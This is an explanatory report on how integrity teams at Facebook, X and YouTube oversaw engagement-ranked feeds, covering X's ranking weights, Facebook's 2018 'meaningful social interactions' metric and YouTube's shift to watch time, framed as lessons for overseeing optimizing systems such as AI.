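# What platform integrity teams learned about overseeing optimizing systems, and what it implies for AI

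## How ranked feeds work and what integrity teams do

Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all use ranked feeds, software that picks posts for each user from a very large pool and orders them, mostly by how likely the user is to react to each one. The companies call these reactions engagement, which includes recorded actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. The same companies employ integrity teams, staff who measure and reduce harm from content, accounts and the ranking itself. ("Trust and safety" is the wider name for such work.) Much of an integrity team's job is to oversee a system that keeps getting better at raising a metric that is only loosely tied to what anyone wants. The job of keeping advanced AI systems under human control looks similar, and integrity teams have years of experience with how such oversight works in practice.

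Companies rank feeds because people use ranked feeds more. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. These figures come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a one-day workshop of 18 platform employees, former employees and academics.

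### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X is the easiest platform to use as an example, because it has published much of its ranking code. When someone opens the "For You" feed, as X (2026) describes in the notes to that code, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and a search model picks those for their similarity to what the user has engaged with before. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. Next, a neural network estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of about fifteen actions on each post, such as liking it, replying, reposting it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by total:

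$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

In August 2026 X also published the weights. According to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), copying a post's link counts for 20, a reply for 5, following the author for 4, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. The Russian-language *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists negative weights for unwelcome actions: −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

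For example, a holiday photo from an account the user follows might compete for the same slot as a political provocation from a stranger. The weights below are X's, but the probabilities are made up.

| Action | Weight | Photo: probability → points | Provocation: probability → points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 → 0.100 | 0.06 → 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 → 0.050 | 0.05 → 0.250 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.001 → 0.020 | 0.004 → 0.080 |
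| Report | −234 | 0.00001 → −0.002 | 0.0002 → −0.047 |
| Total | | 0.168 | 0.313 |

X also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which lowers the provocation's score to 0.235. It still scores well above the photo, even though the user is more than three times as likely to like the photo and twenty times as likely to report the provocation.

Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that one viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Antipov reports that X added a comment to correct some readers of the code, who took the −234 to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would barely affect the score.

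Small changes to the weights can reverse an outcome. In July 2026 X began to favor posts between people who follow each other. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that data on mutual follows had been missing and that the reply section had come to feel "more like a battleground" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post about the code, puts the boost at 15 extra points on the reply weight. If the two people in the example follow each other, the boost raises the photo's reply term from 0.05 to 0.20 and its total to 0.318, so the photo now wins even though the posts and the people are the same.

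People still choose the weights in X's system, and they have no agreed method for it. X says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature," which is probably a fair description of the prediction step, since a model learns that from users' past behavior. Cunningham and colleagues explain that choosing weights is hard because experiments can cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and ordinary usage data mixes up the effect of an action with differences between the people who take it. So the weights have changed over time. In the version that Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. By August 2026 the ratio was five to one. The penalty for "not interested" then rose in four steps to −55.72 by December, according to *X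 AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release.

### How a change gets approved

Platform staff settle most questions about ranking with an A/B test. One random sample of users gets the proposed change and another keeps the old version. Because users are assigned at random, any difference between the groups beyond random noise comes from the change. At a launch review, managers use the results to decide whether to ship the change. Some of the metrics are targets, and others are guardrail metrics, which a change may not worsen beyond a fixed limit. Companies also keep holdout groups, random sets of users who go without a batch of new features for months, so that staff can measure the combined effect of many small launches.

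All this makes "the platform maximizes engagement" a vaguer claim than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can pursue a metric:

- company-wide goals, such as daily users or revenue
- team goals, which staff measure against a holdout group, typically over 6 to 12 months
- the numbers that decide a launch, from tests that typically last one or two weeks
- the weights inside the ranking formula

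The measured effect of a ranking change can depend on how long the experiment runs. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down things like clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more post views. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A manager who saw only the one-month result would conclude that quality terms reduce activity, but the two-year result supports the opposite conclusion. The effect reversed at some point between the two measurements, so a team with a six-month goal could have seen either result.

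Short tests also miss whole categories of effect. In the long-running comparisons with chronological feeds, the companies measured effects on viewers but not on the people who write the posts. When a publisher changes style to suit a new formula, the whole audience sees the change, including the control group, so comparing the groups tends to hide its effect. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being or political polarization are hard to detect because they are small. Even large ranking changes typically move these outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a twentieth of the usual spread between people) over six weeks. As the same paper stresses, this does not show that platforms have no effect on well-being, but it does mean that a launch review will usually have a precise figure for clicks and no usable one for well-being.

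The results a team gets credit for therefore shape what it builds. Sahar Massachi, a former platform engineer who co-founded the Integrity Institute, an association of people who have done integrity work, compares product development to climbing a hill in fog. Engineers change a setting slightly, check whether growth went up, and keep the change if it did. Massachi writes that every team has its own metrics, but the company judges all their experiments by the same few top-level numbers, mostly growth and engagement. After years of this, nearly every setting is at its growth-maximizing value, so almost any change an integrity team makes will reduce growth. Once the integrity team has won the argument for changing a setting, any other team can easily increase growth by changing it back, often without knowing the reason for the original change.

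This seems right as a description of the incentives. The claim that integrity work nearly always reduces growth is weaker, since Facebook's two-year holdout suggests the opposite for at least some of that work, and Massachi allows for exceptions. Integrity work may reduce growth over the period managers consider when making launch decisions, but not over a longer one. In that case, the integrity team would face the same conflict over launches even though the loss was temporary.

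### What integrity teams can do

Integrity teams have four main tools. The bluntest is removal. Facebook finds violations through user reports and through AI classifiers that scan posts at upload, according to *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, a survey written from the perspective of Facebook's parent company, Meta. If a classifier flags a post with very high confidence, Facebook may remove it at once. Less certain cases go to paid reviewers, and suspected misinformation goes to outside fact-checkers, who are far fewer and much slower. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would require more confidence before removing posts. He called this a tradeoff, since Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Changes to Meta’s Censorship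 and Misinformation Policies*.

Demotion leaves a post up but lowers its ranking score, so fewer people see it. Facebook does this to some flagged posts while reviewers check them. The effect can be hard to predict. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network by resharing. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% barely changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% shrank the reach tenfold because the chain of reshares died out. The exact numbers are specific to the toy model, but a tipping point is plausible for anything that spreads from person to person. Demotion is also hard for outsiders to notice, since a post's reach varies a lot anyway.

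Friction means making an action slightly harder. A platform might add a step before a user can reshare a post, or make it harder to run searches that sellers of illegal goods or adults looking for children rely on. Account limits apply to the person or page behind the posts. Facebook counts strikes against accounts that break its rules, and X attaches labels to accounts and posts. Antipov describes how some of X's labels stop the system from recommending a post to strangers but still let followers see it.

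Integrity teams judge whether their efforts work by tracking measures such as prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content.

Integrity staff usually work inside the company, alongside the product teams and under the same top executives. They can write classifiers and propose demotions, but a ranking team with engagement goals normally controls the feed, and integrity proposals that affect it must pass the same launch process as any others. Integrity teams therefore mostly have to use data to persuade other teams, rather than setting rules as a regulator would.

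### Three optimizers and a proxy

In this report, an optimizer is any process that keeps changing its behavior to raise a score. Integrity teams faced three of them. The obvious one is the ranking model, which selects whatever posts score well under its formula, whether or not they provoke outrage or contain lies.

Publishers, politicians, spammers and ordinary users also optimize, by noticing what gets reach and making more of it. Cunningham and colleagues recount that in 2019 Facebook found that a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American audiences had administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement. People who post also adapt to enforcement, because banning one trick leaves the reward for finding the next. Massachi (2022), in *Ranked Feeds and the Harms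 They Pose*, compares this to putting a ten-foot dam across a river that runs down into a valley. X now faces the same problem. According to Mick, in November 2026 it added labels for posts that fish for replies and a rule that such posts earn no points for the replies they attract, though he could not confirm that the rule was active.

The company is the third optimizer. It runs thousands of experiments and keeps the changes that improve the metrics it targets. Unlike the ranking model, it can also reorganize or overrule the integrity team.

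All three optimize a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. A platform may want satisfied users who return for years, but no one can observe that for a single post at a single moment, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains. The platform can, however, see immediately whether a user clicked, and it can do so for every post. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

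This can happen in two ways. The first requires no change in anyone's behavior. Comments may track real interest across ordinary posts, but a system that picks the posts with the most comments will also pick those that draw comments for other reasons, such as anger. The second is that people adapt to the system. TikTok appears to treat watching a video to the end as a strong sign of interest, and people finish short videos more often, which may be why videos under 15 seconds kept dominating the platform after it dropped its length limit. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that found a current case on X, where the ranking treats users' outrage as interest and serves them more of it.

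### Engagement near the limit of the rules

The best-known statement of the problem is from a 2018 note in which Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post, on average, the closer it comes to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. He added that this held "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", as Massachi quotes him. If that is true, stricter rules do not solve the problem, because the most engaging permitted posts will then be the ones just inside the new line. Zuckerberg's remedy, which Packt Hub reported at the time, was to demote borderline content, so that posts would lose reach as they approached the line instead of gaining it.

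Zuckerberg illustrated this with a curve that had no numbers, and no one can directly measure a post's "closeness to the line." Massachi proposes a version that platforms could check and publish, which uses the share of posts that are harmful at each level of predicted engagement. Some internal results fit the pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be scored as low quality by the company's own system. In another analysis, from 2020, users rated the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world" more often than average.

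When Facebook and Instagram switched users to chronological feeds in a 2020 experiment, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ordinary feeds ranked posts using both engagement and quality terms that integrity staff had added. The chronological feeds lost much of the protection those terms provided, so the result may reflect the value of the quality terms more than any benefit of engagement ranking.

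Data on the posts people actually saw can mislead in a subtler way. A post gets into the feed by being engaging or by having a high quality score, so posts with neither never appear. Engagement and quality will therefore look negatively correlated among the visible posts, even if they are unrelated in the full pool. The workshop participants knew this and still thought the underlying conflict between the two was real and large, especially for political and health content. Their opinion deserves some weight because they had access to the data, though outsiders cannot check it.

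### How far to trust the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about integrity teams comes from sources with some built-in bias. The largest is the Facebook Papers, more than 1,300 internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, shared with Congress and journalists in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) describes how a committee of outside experts reviewed and redacted the papers before Gizmodo published them in batches. Haugen chose what to copy from the parts of the company she could see, and she had a case to make, so a document's absence from the collection proves very little.

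The documents that remain are also easy to misread. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker said that most of them are posts and comment threads from Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook, where anyone could post about anything, whether or not they knew the subject. The worker described much of what reporters called internal debate as "posters posting because they are procrastinating from doing their real job", and said that most of these people had no part in the decision. The redactions hide names and job titles, so readers often cannot tell the head of a research team from an uninvolved employee. The worker still thought the papers were newsworthy. Facebook's executives were making much the same complaint in public, which is some reason for caution, but this worker came from the integrity side and had less to gain from making it.

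A leaked experiment with a sample, a control group and a measured result is therefore much stronger evidence than a leaked opinion. An angry post shows that somebody at the company raised a concern, but it is little help in judging whether the concern was correct or whether an executive read it.

Testimony has the opposite problem, because it comes from known speakers who are also known to favor one side. Whistleblowers have usually fallen out with the company, and executives under oath have to consider their lawyers and shareholders. Trial exhibits are often genuine internal records, but each side's lawyers choose the ones that help their case.

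Company publications can be accurate and still omit important information. When X released ranking code in January 2026, Elon Musk called it a victory for transparency, but researchers told Engadget that it was of little use for understanding how the platform worked (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release, which included the actual weights, was much better. Outsiders still cannot determine from the weights which posts the formula favors in practice, because that depends on predicted probabilities that X computes from user data it does not release.

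## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed's target to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted count of likes, comments, reshares and similar actions. This is probably the best documented metric change at any platform, because the Facebook Papers include notes on how staff chose the weights, what they later found wrong with them and which fixes executives accepted.

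### A public reason and a private one

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. Posts that people wrote about their own lives, which the company called "original broadcast" posts, had been falling for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. People inside the company feared that users would eventually stop using Facebook altogether, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents. One data scientist later wrote that the teams who studied the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined." Their best guess was that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

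In public, Zuckerberg gave well-being as the reason for the change. He cited research that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Mosseri (2018), the head of the News Feed (Facebook's name for its main feed), gave the same reason in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, which promised a feed that was "less about consuming media in isolation."

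The two reasons are compatible, and an employee gave both in an internal training video, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the reasons require different measurements. A team worried about falling comments could just count them, but one worried about well-being would want to know how people felt after using the feed.

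### Points for each interaction

Facebook put the first version of the metric together in little over a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN article on the internal notes, describes the process. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Data scientists also looked at experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. A spokeswoman said Facebook also tested three strengths of the formula on a subset of users before launch.

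In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, and so was a reshare without added text. A comment, message or reshare was worth 30 if it was "significant", meaning it had at least about five different words or, for a message or reshare, a photo or video. (Metz gives 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 or 30 depending on the reply.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a closeness factor, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

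Suppose a thousand people see each of two posts, a wedding photo and an attack on everyone who voted the other way. The counts below are made up, and the example assumes that interactions between friends count in full.

| Action | Points each | Wedding photo: number → points | Attack: number → points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 120 → 120 | 30 → 30 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 10 → 50 | 20 → 100 |
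| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 40 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 → 60 | 14 → 420 |
| Total | | 230 | 590 |

The photo gets nearly twice as many interactions and four times as many likes, but the attack scores much higher. Most of its points come from 14 comments, which could all be insults.

The closeness multiplier gives some protection here. If everyone arguing under the attack is a stranger to its author, its total drops to 177 and it ranks below the photo. If they belong to the same group, its total is 295 and it still outranks the photo. Reshares probably weakened this protection, since an article from a distant page becomes a friend's post once a friend reshares it, and any argument underneath is then between friends. "Friend" was also a loose category by 2018. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, quotes an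 internal presentation from that May in which an employee argued that ranking had removed almost any downside to adding people one barely knew, because the feed would rarely show their posts.

The research behind the weights was mostly about how much people valued feedback on their own posts. Jenna Burrell, of the research organization Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the note on the weights does not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Many survey respondents put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but Facebook still gave a plain reshare five times the value of a like.

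Facebook used MSI both to rank posts and to judge experiments, which made flaws in the metric hard to spot in launch reviews. If a ranking change produced more angry threads, MSI went up and the change looked like a success.

### Downstream MSI

Part of the formula concerned people other than the viewer. A model called downstream MSI predicted how much sharing and commenting a post would cause as it passed along a chain of reshares, and a high prediction raised the post's rank. The articles do not give the exact formula, but the idea is roughly this:

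$$\text{score} = \text{points expected from this viewer} + P(\text{viewer reshares}) \times \text{points expected further down the chain}$$

A viewer might have a 2% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of writing a significant comment and a 1% chance of resharing it without text. Those add up to 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37 points. If a reshare would lead to 100 points of activity further down the chain, the downstream term adds another 1.00. Nearly three quarters of the score comes from the predicted behavior of other people, so the post can rank high for someone who has little interest in it.

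This term rewarded posts that spread widely, as harmful posts often did. Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares."

### What staff found after the launch

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, content from close contacts was more reliable and meant more to users than posts from people they barely knew. A research note from November 2019, which Metz quotes, called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018, including revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the note recorded a rise in time spent looking at the News Feed. These are different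 measures, so both accounts may be right.

Despite these numbers, many users told Facebook in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying." It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to get seen. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." He had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found in November that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The problem extended to 13 other popular publishers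 and domains. This does not establish that negative comments cause clicks, because an upsetting story could produce both, but either way a publisher would have a reason to write stories that provoke such comments.

European political parties had similar complaints, which two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They told the researchers they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works."

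Politicians have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity, so outside data are useful. A Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) included an analysis by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative messages from the major Polish parties became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, which supports the complaint. However, Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn more negative in 2015, after it lost an election, and the governing party, Law and Justice, leaned more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happens elsewhere. The reward for negative posts probably did increase, but the 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate, and Batorski's data suggest that other parties did not change in the same way.

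### Zuckerberg's condition

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Its advantage is that nobody needs to judge what a post contains. Staff later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, weakening it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

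Even for those topics the fix was partial, because it depended on classifiers to recognize civic and health posts. Haugen told senators in 2021 that 80–90% of such content still had the old ranking, according to the official hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). Facebook's own staff described the same weakness in an internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, where they wrote that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test in those countries of three measures that did not need the classifier: slowing posts moving quickly down a reshare chain, demoting reshares two or more steps from the original, and removing downstream MSI for all content.

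In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented several proposals to Zuckerberg, including removing the downstream boost more widely. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing this but did not think they could "go broad", and added: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This made MSI a guardrail metric for the work that was supposed to correct MSI. If Facebook stops rewarding some comments and reshares, it will usually get fewer of them, so most fixes will reduce the metric. The word "material" left room for some fixes, but the integrity team had the burden of proof.

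Haugen's account is harsher. She testified that Zuckerberg refused to remove downstream MSI, even in countries at risk of violence, if doing so had any effect on overall MSI. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already making changes in a few such countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, and that Zuckerberg declined to expand them if that would reduce engagement. Their version is closer to Stepanov's words. Haugen also suggested that Zuckerberg refused because employees' bonuses depended on MSI, but told the senators this was only her interpretation.

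Facebook was quicker to adjust MSI when it hurt growth. In April 2018, three months after the launch, it found that the metric was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would combine MSI with more video. Peretti complained that autumn, and the partial fix to downstream MSI followed about 18 months later. The ranking team had already concluded in early 2019 that optimizing for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to the app.

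MSI also became an obstacle to its own stated purpose. Zuckerberg had introduced it partly as a remedy for passive video watching. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) summarizes an experiment in which a researcher turned off video autoplay, hoping people would write more of their own posts. The researcher thought the change might be good for well-being but would be hard to launch widely, because MSI and long sessions would drop immediately.

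Facebook also refused changes for reasons other than engagement. The same article describes an internal post from August 2019 about an update that would have favored news sources users rated as trustworthy. According to the post, Facebook dropped the update to avoid accusations of anti-conservative bias.

### The weight of an angry reaction

In 2017, before MSI, Facebook started counting each reaction emoji as five likes, while telling the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes." An employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) used leaked documents to trace how the weights changed.

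| Date | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on civic and health misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That July a proposal began to circulate to cut the value of several reactions, possibly to zero. The company stopped a worldwide version of the change at the last minute because it did not want to treat some emotions differently from others. One employee made a reasonable case for caution, pointing out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

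Further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. This helped bring about the 2020 cuts, though public relations also influenced the details. According to a planning document quoted by Metz, staff asked the communications team whether a final weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable."

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus do not report the size of the effects, and the change may not explain all of the improvement, because Facebook altered other weights at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and were an easy way to game the system. But if the result is roughly right,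 Facebook waited 14 months after the first proposal in July 2019 to make an improvement that did not reduce activity.

Reason (2021) objected that this story leaves out the "love" reaction, which had the same weight and was about 25 times as common, at 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook singled out anger for a reward. There were also 63 billion likes a week, so at one point per like and five per reaction, anger would account for only about 2% of the points from these three buttons. But an average across all posts is a poor guide to the harm, because angry reactions clustered on the worst posts, where the weight mattered most.

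High weights could also overpower demotions. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. When the system classified a post as bad, it could halve the score, which was enough to bury most posts. A post with a billion points still had 500 million after the cut and stayed at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. A team that checked only whether its classifier had caught the post and applied the penalty would have missed this.

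### Ranking and political division

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Facebook expanded on this in an October 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It argued that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, that it had fallen in some countries where social media use was high, and that polarizing content also spreads on messaging apps that have no ranking.

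These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but most of the leaked staff findings are about the narrower question of whether the formula changed what appeared in feeds and what publishers and parties chose to post. The memo partly supports the findings about feeds. It acknowledges that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or old classmate with extreme views.

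The evidence is strongest on what appeared in feeds, because Facebook changed specific ranking terms and measured less misinformation afterwards. It is weaker on publishers and political parties, because the new formula applied to all of them at once, leaving no comparison group. There is very little evidence about users' political attitudes. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that the 2020 feed experiments changed what people saw but did not notably affect their attitudes over three months.

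Evidence from outside studies of content is mixed. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected 193 million posts from a sample of the pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They estimate that the 2018 change raised the political share of posts by 15.5% in the first year and 22.1% by the fourth, while the number of political posts barely changed. They attribute this to Facebook filtering out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But their data cover what pages published, not what users saw, so it seems more likely that non-political pages lost reach and posted less. The estimates compare actual numbers with a forecast from earlier trends, and the researchers warn that events such as elections and the pandemic could have affected them.

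*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that in six countries, news organizations' negative posts were less common than their other posts and drew less engagement. This counts strongly against a simple theory that negativity always increases engagement. It counts less against Peretti's complaint, which was about posts that start arguments. The "21 Things" post might well not count as negative in tone, and the study covers only news organizations, not political parties or ordinary users.

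### Facebook's ranking since MSI

Facebook has moved away from parts of the 2018 formula, at least for politics. In August 2021 it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive topics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The integrity team had argued something similar before the April 2020 briefing. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz et al., 2025) found that news also became less visible on the platform.

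The focus on friends and family also weakened. In an April 2022 email published by Internal Tech Emails (2025), Zuckerberg approved of shifting resources from other Facebook features to Reels, its short videos. He wrote that engagement was steady in many places but that the app's "cultural relevance is decreasing quickly", which he worried might be an early sign of trouble. Zaman and colleagues note that feeds increasingly include recommended posts from sources the user does not follow.

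Much less is public about the ranking targets of 2025 and 2026. Facebook has long kept its weights secret, often saying that publishing them would help people with bad intentions. In his January 2025 announcement, Zuckerberg said Meta would bring political content back into its feeds. In the United States, Meta also stopped demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. A false post there that breaks no other rule can now keep the rank its predicted engagement gives it.

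## YouTube's move from watch time to satisfaction and limits on borderline videos

YouTube changed its ranking target in 2012, later added viewer surveys to it, and in 2019 began demoting certain videos even when their viewers liked them. YouTube reported that the demotions cut viewing of those videos from recommendations by 70%. No leak on the scale of the Facebook Papers covers these decisions, so most of the evidence comes from YouTube's own statements, interviews with staff, and outside experiments.

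### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube's recommendations favored videos that got many views. A view counted even if the viewer left after a few seconds, so uploaders used racy thumbnails and misleading titles to attract clicks. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who took over search and recommendations in 2011, wanted to target watch time instead. He proposed this to YouTube's leaders that September and took six months to persuade them, according to Corby-Tuech's essay *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which draws on a book by the investor John Doerr. YouTube made the change in its suggested videos in March 2012 and in its search results later that year.

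YouTube told uploaders that, under the new target, it favored videos that lengthened a viewer's whole visit, including time spent on whatever they watched next. It argued that people who watched more were happier with what they found, and that longer viewing would also bring in more revenue.

The switch immediately cut views by 20%, Goodrow recalled in a 2021 post for YouTube. This was a terrible result by the old metric, but management had already decided that views were the wrong target. In 2020, by contrast, Facebook's executives judged fixes to MSI partly by their effect on MSI.

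### A billion hours a day

In the fall of 2012 YouTube's executives set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the 2012 level. The Information reported that they told employees the goal mattered more than revenue and would guide every major decision. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later said it had been "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else," according to *YouTube’s Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* (Thompson, 2020), a Wired article that VideoNuze reposted. YouTube introduced neural networks to pick recommendations in 2015. It reached the goal in October 2016, and by then recommendations accounted for about 70% of watch time. In *You know what’s cool?*, Goodrow (2017) wrote that the billion hours represented people's enjoyment of the videos.

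A 2019 Bloomberg investigation, which the Daily Herald ran as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, describes how this affected other priorities. Bloomberg spoke to more than 20 current and recent employees, most of them anonymously. Paul Covington, who helped design the neural network, told a conference in 2017 that a separate product division chose the metric and that "it's not really left up to us."

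Yonatan Zunger, a Google privacy engineer who spoke to Bloomberg on the record, proposed a middle category for videos that came close to breaking the rules before he left in 2016. These videos would stay on the site but no longer be recommended. The head of YouTube policy rejected the proposal, but YouTube adopted much the same idea about three years later.

Other accounts in the article are harder to check. After a video calling survivors of the 2018 Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" went viral, policy staff suggested limiting the trending page to vetted news sources, and management refused. A former employee said that fewer than 20 people were on the trust and safety staff at the end of 2017. Another employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement rivaled that of music, sports and gaming. That result depends heavily on which videos the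 employee included, and someone familiar with the executive team did not recall seeing it.

YouTube also nearly started paying uploaders for engagement. It planned to pool its income and pay them by how many people watched and for how long, even on videos without ads, under a plan called Project Bean. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the plan in October 2017, partly because he thought it could worsen filter bubbles, according to two people familiar with the discussion. A third person said the reason was the complexity of the payments. YouTube disputed Bloomberg's wider claim that it put engagement above everything else, and said it had spent the previous two years working on its content problems.

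Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer, was the best-known critic from inside the company. He wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop* that one of his main tasks had been to increase time spent on YouTube. In 2016 he began running software that opened a video and then repeatedly followed the "Up next" recommendation. MIT Technology Review (2018) reported that for searches such as "vaccines facts", the software ended up at conspiracy theories and anti-science videos. But Chaslot stopped working on YouTube in 2011, before the switch to watch time, so his claims about later years rest on this software. He also chose the search terms himself. YouTube said it could not reproduce his results. Chaslot replied that the company could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends, according to The Next Web (2019).

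### Predicting what viewers would say in a survey

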